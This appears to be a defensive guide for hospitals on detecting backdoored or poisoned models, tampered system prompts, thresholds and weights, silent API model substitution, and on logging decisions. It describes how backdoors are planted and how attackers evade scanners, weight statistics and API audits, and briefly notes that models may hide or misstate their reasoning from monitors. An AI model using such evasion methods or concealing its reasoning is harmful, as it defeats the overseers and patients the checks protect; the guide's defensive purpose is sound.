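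Human review of a random sample is more promising here than for web data. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes on 20,000 letters, 250 of them poisoned, and a clinician reads 500 chosen at random. The sample would contain about six poisoned letters on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.2%. With 50 poisoned letters in the full set, that chance rises to 29%. The clinician must also recognise a poisoned letter, which a clean-label attack would prevent. In the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, only about one document in 600,000 was poisoned, so a sample small enough for a person to read would almost certainly contain none.

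### Feedback from users

Many developers also train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Usually, raters choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to score well on those predictions. A dishonest rater can choose the harmful answer whenever a trigger appears in the question. Souly and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers planted a backdoor this way, and a later benchmark that confirmed such attacks are feasible.

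The researchers controlled the data in these experiments, so the results don't show how many ratings an outsider would need to plant in a commercial service. A hospital should still know whether ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its software are used for training. If they are, anyone with a login can add to the training data, and the ratings need the same checks as the rest of it.

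Filters also perform poorly on data from users. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned contributions with 5,040 genuine ones and tried several detectors, including a language model as judge. Most configurations found none of the poison, and the best one missed more than half. A safer arrangement keeps feedback separate until a named person approves it and limits how many examples each account can contribute.

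### Tests with the training data and the weights

A buyer with both the training data and the weights can look for suspicious examples. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called activations, before it gives an answer. Poisoned X-rays labelled "normal" share a feature that genuine normal X-rays lack, so their activations tend to lie to one side of the rest.

The spectral signature method takes all the examples with one label, finds the direction in which their activations vary most, and scores each example by

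**score = (distance from the class average along that direction)²**

Suppose 90 genuine images lie at 0 on this line and 10 poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 1, so each genuine image scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 81. Reviewers then inspect the images with the highest scores.

Activation clustering splits the examples with each label into two groups by similarity and flags the smaller group. It always produces two groups, even when the data are clean, so Tamang's version flags the smaller group only if it contains no more than 35% of the examples with that label.

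Tamang averaged the two results into a combined score and tested it on the chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday photographs. Each row of the table is an average of five training runs. AUC here measures how well the score ranks poisoned images above clean ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

| Images | Poisoned share | Trigger works | Spectral AUC | Poison found by clustering | Combined AUC |
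|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs | 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs | 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs | 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

In the last row, both tests failed completely, although the backdoor worked almost every time. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 images each. Poisoning 10% of the collection moved 5,000 images into one class, so half of that class was poisoned. That is above the 35% limit, which probably explains why clustering raised no flag. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral test failed, but the arithmetic above suggests a reason. With 50 genuine images at 0 and 50 poisoned ones at 10, the average is 5 and every image scores 25, so the scores can't separate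 the two groups. Buyers should therefore also count the images under each label, since a class that has doubled in size is suspicious.

On clean X-rays, the clustering method raised no false alarms. On clean photographs, it raised none in three of five runs but flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the images in the other two. Even at the lower rate, reviewing the 1,499 flagged images would take about 25 hours at a minute each.

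The X-ray results are encouraging but easy to overrate, because the images were only 28 pixels wide, the trigger was a bright square, and the simulated attacker didn't try to avoid detection. Tamang names an existing attack on medical images that was designed to get past such defences, but the study didn't test it.

### Tests with the weights alone

Buyers of a language model rarely get its training data, but they can download the weights of many models. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that switches on hidden behaviour. Trying every phrase is impossible, so the methods have to narrow the search, and they differ mainly in how they do this.

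Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that models memorise training data. When the scanner feeds a backdoored model the special markers that normally surround a user's message, the model tends to repeat pieces of its poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. A real trigger makes the model largely ignore the rest of the prompt and give an unusually predictable answer. The method takes little computing power because it needs no further training and no guess about the hidden behaviour.

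Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the test found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft says it may miss backdoors whose responses vary. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test generated text without the special markers, so it is evidence against relying on memorised text alone but doesn't measure how well the full scanner works.

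If a hospital starts by estimating a 5% chance of a backdoor, as in the earlier example, a clean result from a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors (36 of 41) lowers that estimate to about 0.6%. If half the plausible backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't find, the estimate falls only to about 2.9%.

Microsoft also found that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often works, so a tester doesn't always need to guess the exact phrase. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted seldom responded to similar-looking phrases. Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor trained on phrases related to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

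ToxScreen, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, is a broader test of how well defenders can find a trigger. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 candidate words, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the words by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They instead found strings that would break the safety training of many models, so finding such a string isn't evidence that a model was tampered with.

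Even the successful method was tested under favourable conditions. The researchers made sure the trigger was on the list, placed each word where they had planted the trigger, and knew what bad behaviour to look for. One of the models gave the wrong answer for 97% of random words, so the trigger's high rank meant nothing. A buyer should probably reject a model that is so easy to mislead, whether or not anyone tampered with it.

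*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) reported a test that needs less computation because it calculates a statistic from the weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then trained two backdoors with a penalty for showing up in this statistic. The test found neither, and both worked as well as backdoors trained without the penalty. As with the defences against altered inputs, a high detection rate on ordinary attacks is weak evidence that the test will catch an attacker who knows about it.

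### Tests through an interface

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for buyers who can only query a rented model. It works when the supplier has fine-tuned a known base model, and is meant to detect poisoning that affects a whole type of task, such as summaries that always mention a certain product. These attacks have no trigger to reconstruct, and an existing trigger scanner found nothing in 18 models poisoned this way.

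The audit gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. It averages the differences for each of 141 tasks and selects the three with the largest averages. Fine-tuning on clean data also changes these probabilities, so the audit then collects both models' full answers to those three tasks. It reports poisoning if the same new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

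Sun and colleagues tried this on 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report that detection rose with the strength of the attack and that clean models produced few false alarms. The audit needs access to the base model and an interface that shows at least the five most likely tokens and their probabilities. It can miss planted content that appears in only a third of answers or is worded differently each time.

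The referral system returns only "urgent" or "routine", so the invented hospital needs a different kind of behavioural probing. It can take 100 letters that should be rated urgent, change one detail at a time, and see whether the rating changes. If 150 clinics send referrals, testing every letter under every clinic's name takes 15,000 ratings, about as many as the system normally makes in 38 days. This would expose the earlier manipulation, which affected only a few clinics, even if none of the original letters came from those clinics.

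If none of the 100 letters changes for a given clinic, the hospital can be 95% confident that the clinic's name alters fewer than 3% of such letters. The test doesn't cover triggers that combine a clinic's name with something else, and testing every pairing of a clinic with one of 1,000 drug names would take 15 million ratings. Matsuoka adds that a trigger can also be a date, a particular software tool or something built up over several messages, and that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside other software. The hospital should therefore run its probes on the complete system, with the real system prompt and document store.

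### Choosing between the tests

The table sets out what each test requires and how far a buyer can rely on a clean result.

| Test | Access | Cost | Published errors | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and clustering | Training data and weights | Low for small images; Tamang used one Windows computer | Nearly all poisoned X-rays found; total failure when half a class was poisoned | No simple trigger in a small part of any class |
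| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Low, with no retraining | 5 of 41 missed; no false alarms in 13 | No short trigger with a fixed response |
| Khilar's weight statistic | Weights | Very low; the model never runs | None of 14 missed; 2 of 2 missed when the attacker prepared for it | No ordinary trigger word in a small fine-tuned model |
| Trying a list of words | Answers, and a known bad behaviour | About 3.6 million answers per setting | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | None of the listed words is a strong trigger |
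| Comparison with the base model | Token probabilities from both models | Over 4,000 prompts to each model, then repeated answers | Few false alarms; weak attacks missed more often | No frequently repeated phrase in the tasks tried |
| Changing one detail at a time | Answers | 15,000 ratings in the example | No general rate | The details tried have little effect on their own |

None of these results proves that a model is free of backdoors. For the referral system, changing one detail at a time is the best first test, because it needs no help from the supplier and tests the decision that matters. If the supplier built its product on a model that anyone can download, the hospital should also ask for the fine-tuned weights, or ask the supplier to scan them while an independent auditor watches. An agency that trains its own model also has the training data, so it should review a random sample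 before training and run the spectral and clustering tests afterwards.

The contract should name the base model and the supplier of the fine-tuning data, since several of the tests depend on that information. It should also identify the exact model files the buyer tested, because a clean result does not cover a model that someone substitutes later.

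## Unapproved changes to an installed system and how to check for them

An attacker who can edit an installed system can manipulate it in minutes by replacing a file, rewriting a sentence of the system prompt or changing one number in the settings. These changes take effect immediately and don't require poisoning the training data. But they make the running system differ from the one the hospital approved, and the hospital can find the difference if it kept an exact record of the approved version.

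The table lists five such changes. The second column is an inference from the usual design of these systems.

| Change | Who could make it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced model weights | Engineers at the supplier or cloud company; anyone who can write to the model's folder | A different file, and usually a restart |
| Edited system prompt | Administrators at the hospital or supplier; an intruder in the database that holds it | Different text, and an edit history if the software keeps one |
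| Altered document store | Staff who maintain the guidance; anyone whose uploads enter automatically | A new, missing or different document |
| Moved threshold | Anyone with access to the settings | One different number, and a jump in the share of cases marked urgent |
| Unannounced supplier update | The supplier, or the company whose model it rents | Perhaps a release note; otherwise only different answers |

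The threshold is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the invented hospital's model scores each referral from 0 to 100, and the software marks scores of 50 or more as urgent. If eight of the day's 48 urgent referrals score between 50 and 54, raising the cut-off to 55 moves all eight to the routine queue. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this change, because the model is still the same.

Supplier updates are usually harmless, so manipulation can be hidden among them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns in its guide that automatic updates can add AI features to existing products without a new purchase to prompt a review. For some medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration also approves a plan that lets the manufacturer make certain changes to the model later. A hospital should ask whether its device has such a plan and what the plan allows, because it can't otherwise tell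 whether a change is authorised.

### The Grok prompt

The best-documented unapproved change involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee edited the chatbot's prompt so that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

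The result was obvious to users. When someone asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary, it replied with a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. These replies stopped within a few hours.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone "circumvented" it, in the company's word, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. An auditor who looked only at the approved changes would therefore have found nothing wrong. The company promised extra checks and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review each change, according to IT-Online.

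A subtler edit made with the same access might have lasted much longer. Engadget describes one from February 2025, when Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for that change too. A missing source is harder to notice than an irrelevant speech about South Africa, but Grok has a large public audience, including people who enjoy finding its mistakes, while a hospital's referral system does not.

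An attacker could add a sentence to the referral system's prompt telling it to treat borderline letters from a few clinics as routine. Staff might notice only that the share of referrals marked urgent had fallen from 12% to 10%. Because the model reads the prompt with every request, the supplier's usage figures might also show 30 more tokens per request, but the attacker could avoid that increase by replacing an existing sentence with one of equal length. Comparing the running prompt with the approved text would reveal either edit immediately.

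Publishing a prompt doesn't prove that it is the one in use. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, and that xAI removed an instruction from its prompt. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for the episode did not appear in its published prompt history. He points out that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. A hospital should update its own prompt records the same way.

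Few buyers can see the supplier's prompt. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic's published updates don't apply to its API, the interface a hospital supplier's software would probably use to access its models.

### Prompts in a writable database

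People who aren't administrators can also change a prompt. In March 2026, the security start-up CodeWall reported that its automated testing agent had gained read and write access to the database behind Lilli, an internal AI assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the database also held Lilli's system prompts, so an intruder could have rewritten them without installing new software.

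McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention prompts, but CodeWall's chief executive told The Stack that McKinsey's security team had read and amended the CodeWall post before publication.

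The vulnerability is therefore well established. The claim about the prompts is plausible, but it depends on the account of CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall didn't publish the exact inputs it used, so outsiders can't confirm all the details. CodeWall does not claim to have changed a prompt.

Database software can usually record every edit to a prompt and the account that made it, although CodeWall writes that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". This works only if the owner has switched on recording and the intruder can't delete the record. A hospital can also prevent such edits by storing prompts where the application can read them but not change them.

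### Recording and checking the approved version

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide treats prompts as part of a system's configuration. A hospital should decide who may edit them, how others review the edits (with a clinician involved if the prompt affects care), and how to restore an earlier version. The guide doesn't specify how many people must approve an edit. Two is a sensible minimum, and the software should enforce it, since xAI's experience shows that staff can bypass a review that depends on their cooperation.

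For the invented referral system, the whole procedure could work like this.

1. The hospital lists everything that can change a rating, including the weights, system prompt, guidance documents, search index, threshold, tool permissions and software version.
2. Once the system passes its acceptance tests, the hospital calculates a cryptographic hash of each item. It keeps the list somewhere the system's administrators can read but not edit.
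3. Whenever the model starts, the loading software checks the developer's signature and the hash of the weights. If either is wrong, it refuses to load the model and staff rate referrals by hand.
4. Nobody can change a prompt, document or setting alone. One person proposes the change, another approves it, and only then does the software install it and record the new hash. In an emergency, one person may restore the last approved version but may not install anything new.
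5. Every hour, a separate computer reads the running components, hashes them and compares the results with the approved list. Any difference goes to someone outside the team that runs the system.

The last step matters even if the others work, because an intruder or a determined employee may get around them. The manipulation in the running example alters a rating about every three hours, so an hourly comparison would usually catch it before it altered any ratings.

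Automatic comparison takes little effort, but it can miss a change that someone reverses between checks. Such a change is easy to make when the software fetches the prompt again for each request. The software can catch it by checking the prompt's hash on every request, which takes a tiny fraction of the time the model needs to answer.

The same rules should apply to AI agents. The guide says an agent must not be able to alter its own instructions or gain access to new tools without human approval.

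### What a hash proves

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If today's hash of the weights matches the one from the day of approval, the weights are identical to those approved.

A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same ones the hospital approved. If the model already had a backdoor at that point, the hash will match every time and the check won't detect it.

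A digital signature shows who vouched for the file. The developer combines the file's hash with a secret key to make the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A signature is better than a hash downloaded from the same website as the model, because an intruder there could replace both the model and its hash. But a signature can't protect against a dishonest employee who is authorised to sign, or someone who has stolen the key.

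Hashes also reveal changes only in what the hospital has chosen to check. For example, an attacker could leave every document in a document store intact but alter the search index so that the page on urgent symptoms never comes up. Hashing the index would reveal the change. The comparison should also run on a separate computer, because an attacker who controls the main one could make it report the approved values.

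### Asking suppliers what is in the product

When a supplier runs part of the system, the hospital needs to know what that part contains. The guide recommends requiring an AI bill of materials for high-risk systems, with a new edition for every significant release. This document names the underlying model and its version, summarises where the fine-tuning data came from, and lists the software libraries, outside services, hosting company and subcontractors. It should also describe the system's known limitations.

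Hospitals often don't know which components their AI products contain because the components reach them through several layers of subcontractors and open-source projects, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026). With a bill of materials listing those components, a hospital that hears of a compromised model can quickly see which of its products use it.

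But the guide's list of contents asks for the model's name and version, not its hash, and the weights can change while the version name stays the same. Buyers should ask for hashes of the weights and the supplier's prompt, and make it a breach of contract to change either without issuing a new bill (a later section covers how soon the supplier must tell its customers). The hospital still has to trust that the reported hashes match the files the supplier actually runs.

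The guide also recommends testing each update on recent cases and comparing the results with the previous version's. For riskier systems it suggests running the new version alongside the old one before relying on it. These tests should catch an update that makes the system worse, but they are unlikely to catch a backdoor.

### Detecting a changed model behind an interface

Many suppliers rent another company's model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a prompt and returns an answer. These suppliers can't hash the weights, so they have to judge from the answers whether the model has changed. Researchers have developed several statistical tests for this, mainly to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, but the tests can also reveal tampering.

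The most sensitive tests use the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends only the letter "x" as the prompt and records the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares the average of ten earlier requests with the average of ten new ones.

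Suppose the average for the token "the" moves from −0.20 to −0.35 and the average for "a" moves from −1.80 to −1.30. The average gap is (0.15 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.325. To check whether chance could explain this gap, the software repeatedly shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups of ten and counts how often the average gap is at least 0.325.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered copies of five small models. The test's AUC, the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, was 0.915. It could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, because even one step slightly changes most of the weights. The method could be valuable against backdoors because the tester doesn't need to know the trigger. It was much weaker against LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and changes the model far less per step, and an attacker might well use it.

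Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The main difficulty is false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise 438 a year, so for live monitoring the team counted only very large jumps. They watched 189 API services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. Of the providers the team had asked about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. Without confirmation, we can't tell how many of the 37 were real.

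Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that needs only the model's text output. The test looks for prompts that the model answers with either of two first words about equally often, even at the setting that should make it most predictable. A tiny change in the model's weights usually breaks this tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

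The test sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier answers per prompt. If nothing has changed and both words are equally likely, three answers to one prompt will all agree a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts at once in about one of every 1,000 checks (0.25⁵). The test reached an AUC of 0.9 and costs about $2.20 a year with hourly checks.

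A 23-day trial on 53 live services found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The researchers couldn't find suitable prompts for about a fifth of the services they tried.

### When only some requests go to another model

These small tests work less well if the provider changes the model for only some requests. If one request in ten goes to a substitute, a check with 15 requests has a 21% chance of reaching only the genuine model. Partial changes can also happen by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

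Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a larger test for this problem in *API-TAIL*. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so the test works only for models with public weights. The auditor uses that copy to score how unlikely the advertised model would be to write each of the service's answers. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for this shift. It then counts the answers that remain extremely unlikely.

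The table shows how often the test caught four substitutes for the model Qwen3.8-27B, using ordinary prompts and each provider's default settings.

| Substitute | 5% of 200 requests | 10% of 200 requests | 25% of 200 requests | 10% of 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
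| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, and each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. The last row is worrying because an attacker could put back an old release with a known weakness, and more requests wouldn't help the auditor detect it. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, the test also flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. The researchers saw this as a complication, but it suggests that the method could sometimes detect a tampered prompt as well.

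*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a different test, IRIS, which asks a service for random numbers or strings because each model tends to favor different ones. IRIS first measures these tendencies in the advertised model and likely substitutes, then calculates how many requests it will need. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. Those figures exclude pairs of models too similar to tell apart.

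IRIS can also be too sensitive for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and it flagged 14 of the pairs. They attribute this to real differences in how the providers compress and run the model. A hospital supplier should therefore compare a service's answers with that service's past answers where possible, not with another provider's.

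A dishonest provider could also recognise the test requests, because a request for random digits or one containing only the letter "x" looks nothing like a referral letter. The provider could then send those requests to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among several ways to evade an audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, which are harder to evade, but its own test never caught a 10% substitution in Mei and colleagues' comparison. The test requests should also come from the account that handles the real referrals, in case someone has changed the model for that customer only.

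The invented hospital can't run most of these tests itself, because its product returns only "urgent" or "routine". It can require the supplier to run them and share the results, or to give an independent auditor access to the API. It could also adapt the idea of a delicate tie by finding five old letters that the system rates urgent about half the time and submitting each three times a day. If the system hasn't changed, all five letters should each get three matching ratings on the same day only about once in three years. The hospital would need to trial this method first, and it won't work if the system always gives the same letter the same rating.

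None of these tests can distinguish an attack from a routine upgrade. But at the rate Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found, a hospital that depends on one model would see about one change a year. That is few enough for the hospital to demand a written explanation from the supplier each time, and to treat the system as possibly compromised until it receives one.

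## Records to keep so that a compromise can be found

A hospital can tell that something has changed by comparing the running system with the approved one. To work out later which patients got a wrong rating in the meantime, and whether a clinician looked at their cases, it also needs a record of every rating, written when the system produces it.

### The decision record

The table shows what the record could contain for one referral at the invented hospital. The approved settings mark scores of 50 or more as urgent.

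| Field | Question it helps answer | Entry for one referral |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Is any record missing, and what else happened at that moment? | 118204; 14 April 2026, 09:12:07 |
| Model version | Did the approved model produce this score? | Version 3.2, with the hash of its weights |
| System prompt version | Which standing instructions applied? | Version 14, with its hash |
| Settings | Did the software treat the score correctly? | Urgent at 55 or above |
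| Input | What did the model read, and who sent it? | Letter from clinic 62, with hashes of the PDF and the extracted text |
| Retrieved documents | Could false or outdated guidance have affected the answer? | Urgent symptoms guidance, version 9, with its hash |
| Output | What rating did the patient get? | Score 52, "routine" |
| Tool calls | What did the system do, and in what order? | Opened letter, fetched guidance, saved rating |
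| Identity and permissions | Whose access did the system use, and what did it allow? | Referral system's own account; may read one letter and write one rating |
| Reviewer's action and time | Did a person really check? | Clinician 27 opened the case at 11:40:10 and confirmed "routine" at 11:40:18; letter not opened |

A score of 52 should have made this referral urgent, but someone had raised the threshold to 55. The model, prompt and guidance match the approved versions, so the investigator can focus on who changed the threshold. A clinician reviewed the case because the family doctor had asked for an urgent appointment, but confirmed the rating in eight seconds without reading the letter.

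If the change lasted 180 days, staff could find the 1,440 altered ratings by searching for scores of 50 to 54 under the raised threshold, instead of rechecking every routine rating.

Published lists of fields tend to be shorter. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies security in health care, lists the exact input and output, the time, the user account, the origin of the request and the model version. The "exact input" will include the system prompt and any retrieved guidance only if the software saves the whole request that goes to the model, rather than just what the user submitted. Either way, the record will lack the threshold, which the software applies after the model has answered. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* comes closer, because its list includes policy settings such as security filters.

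A recorded version number helps investigators only if someone still has that version. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends keeping the weights, configuration and prompt templates of every deployed model, so that investigators can reconstruct how it behaved. They can then give the approved version the same letter and compare the ratings. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so one run isn't enough. If the approved version rates the letter urgent in all 20 of 20 runs, a recorded "routine" is suspicious. A hospital that rents its model can't keep the weights, so its contract should require the supplier to keep each version for as long as the hospital keeps the records.

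### Logging what an agent does

An agent needs a fuller record because one task can involve dozens of actions. The Council's guide is voluntary, but it treats logging every action as a baseline requirement. Each entry must show the action, the data the agent read or changed, the goal or event that triggered the action, the agent's own account and the person who authorised the agent to operate. It must also include the agent's reasoning, "to the extent the architecture supports it". Agents must not use a shared human login.

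Suppose the discharge assistant proposes taking a patient off a blood thinner. If it works under a nurse's login, the log shows only that the nurse proposed the change. If it has its own account and the log records the time of every step, an investigator might see that the assistant opened a letter from an outside clinic and proposed the change two seconds later, without opening the patient's test results. The investigator would then know to examine the letter. The log should also include refused actions, such as an attempt to open another patient's chart, because a refusal may be the only sign of a failed prompt injection.

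S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a summary of the multinational guidance on agents, adds the agent's memory to the list of things to log. In the Doctronic test, for example, a log of the later chat alone wouldn't have shown that the false dose came from a stored note.

An agent's written reasoning is only partial evidence of why it acted. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. The reasoning they do write may also leave out the real cause of an action. If the discharge assistant's reasoning cites abnormal test results but the log shows that the assistant never opened them, the investigator should rely on the log.

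### The US federal logging rule

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets a minimum for how long US agencies must keep security logs. Its memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), took effect on 22 May 2026 and gives agencies two aims. The first is continuous event monitoring, which means watching activity in real time so that staff can respond quickly to anything unusual. The second is threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics, which means reconstructing what an intruder did after a known or suspected compromise.

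For the first aim, agencies must keep logs searchable for six months, so that analysts can use them immediately. For the second, they must keep logs retrievable for twelve months, though someone may have to restore them from an archive. The rule also covers systems that third parties run on an agency's behalf, but it exempts national security systems and some defence and intelligence systems. It has no explicit provision for suppliers that rent their model from another company, so the agency's contract should cover that case.

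M-26-14 doesn't name AI records. It mentions AI as a tool for attackers and as a way to analyse logs, but none of the 11 activities that the logs must support refers to prompts, model versions or outputs. Some of its general requirements would still help. For example, agencies must be able to identify who performed an operation and which data they modified. That should cover an edit to a system prompt stored in a database.

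The follow-up guidance, CISA's (2026) Logging Reference Architecture, published on 20 August, does name them. According to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, it tells agencies to log user prompts, system prompts, model outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and model lineage (where a model came from and how it has changed). Barmettler, whose company sells logging assessments, doesn't mention retrieved documents or the reviewer's action, so an agency should add those itself.

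*CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies had to submit their logging plans by 18 November. Under M-26-14, they must reach the first level of its maturity scale by 18 December 2026 and the "Advanced" level by 6 July 2027. Barmettler warns that the six-month minimum still applies, even though the Advanced level requires only three months of searchable logs. These requirements do not bind the invented hospital, but CISA encourages state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure to measure themselves against the guidance.

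### A compromise that began fourteen months ago

Suppose the manipulation of the referral system began fourteen months ago, which is about how long the Californian benefit fraud lasted. Suppose also that the manipulation altered eight ratings a day and that the hospital kept its logs for the federal minimum.

| Age of the records | Can an investigator use them? | Altered ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | Yes, immediately | 1,464 |
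| 6 to 12 months | Yes, after restoring them | 1,456 |
| 12 to 14 months | Perhaps not, because the hospital may have deleted them | 488 |

The last row matters more than its size suggests because it includes the start of the attack. In the oldest surviving record, the threshold is already 55, so the log shows no change. The investigator can't tell who changed the threshold or how they got in, and has no records from before the attack to compare with later ones. The letters and ratings probably survive in the patients' own records, but staff would have to recheck about 22,000 routine referrals by hand to find the 488. Each day that automatic deletion continues, it removes the log records for another eight altered ratings.

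The previous federal rule would have covered the whole period. Splunk, which sells log analysis software, describes it as a strict 30-month requirement. OMB dropped it because keeping so much data of doubtful use was "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the 2023 deadline for the required level of logging, Federal News Network reports. That level covered more than retention, but the finding suggests that many agencies never had the full protection the old rule was meant to provide.

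Cost is a good reason to limit network logs, which record every connection between machines, but not decision records. At 5 kilobytes each, the hospital's decision records for three years would take up about 2 gigabytes. Keeping data in fast search tools is what makes it expensive, and Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA warns against loading everything into one analytics platform for this reason. The hospital could keep six months of decision records in its search tool and the rest in cheap storage.

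Keeping records for three years would be sensible, since the longest attack campaign in Rahi and colleagues' data lasted two. The hospital has to choose that period deliberately, because Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends 90 to 180 days in its analytics store, with a separate setting for long-term retention. An administrator who overlooked the long-term setting could be left with three months of records.

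### Privacy and the danger of a large log

The main reason to keep full records is that nobody can review a decision without them. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. As the title indicates, they think prompts count as federal records only in narrow circumstances, so an agency shouldn't rely on records law to preserve the evidence.

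Privacy law limits these records. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. Security is a legitimate reason to keep a log, but the hospital must be able to justify what it records and when it will delete the log.

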